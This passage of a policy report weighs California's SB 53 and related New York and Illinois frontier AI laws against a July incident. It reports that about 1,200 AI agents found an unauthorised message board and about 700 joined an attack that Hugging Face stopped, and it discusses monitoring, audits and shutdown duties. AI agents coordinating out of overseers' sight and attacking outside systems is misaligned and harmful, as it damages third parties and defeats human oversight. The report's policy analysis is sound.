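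OpenAI's request is good evidence that it considers such monitoring feasible for itself, but weaker evidence that smaller developers could manage it. OpenAI already had strong reasons to improve its monitoring after July, so a legal requirement might add little to its work while imposing a larger burden on competitors.

Two other states have passed frontier AI laws. Illinois's SB 315 is the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California legislators had removed audits from SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena point out that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does, so companies could have made the same argument in those states for not reporting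 the July intrusion.

The outside investigation of that intrusion suggests that auditors could reconstruct a complicated incident if a company gave them access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, established that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited their inquiry to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to judge its safeguards or its response. A legal right of access matters because, without one, the company being investigated can decide which questions outsiders may ask, as OpenAI did here.

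In early September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to agree on limits to the pace of development that third parties would verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see such an agreement as a substitute for legislation.

Congress could still override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but Mission Local reported in September that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told the site they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still thought regulation belonged at the federal level and called for an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the July incident.

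### Investment, shutdown and modified copies

Investors have kept funding AI companies in California since SB 53 took effect. The L.A. Times cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is strong evidence against any claim that a disclosure law would drive AI investment out of the state. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, which would have imposed heavier duties and larger potential liabilities. Because so much of the money is linked to two companies, the total is also a poor measure of how smaller start-ups have fared.

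SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, so it has not tested whether companies could comply with one. The July intrusion is still relevant to how useful such a duty would be. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI could have switched off models running on its own machines, but it first had to notice the attack.

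Experience with SB 53 has also not shown whether a developer could take responsibility for copies of its models that others have modified. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Hugging Face both concerned models that OpenAI had modified and was running, so neither involved what strangers do with published weights. Wiener told Mission Local in September that "countless" open models were already available for anyone to download and manipulate, many of them from overseas.
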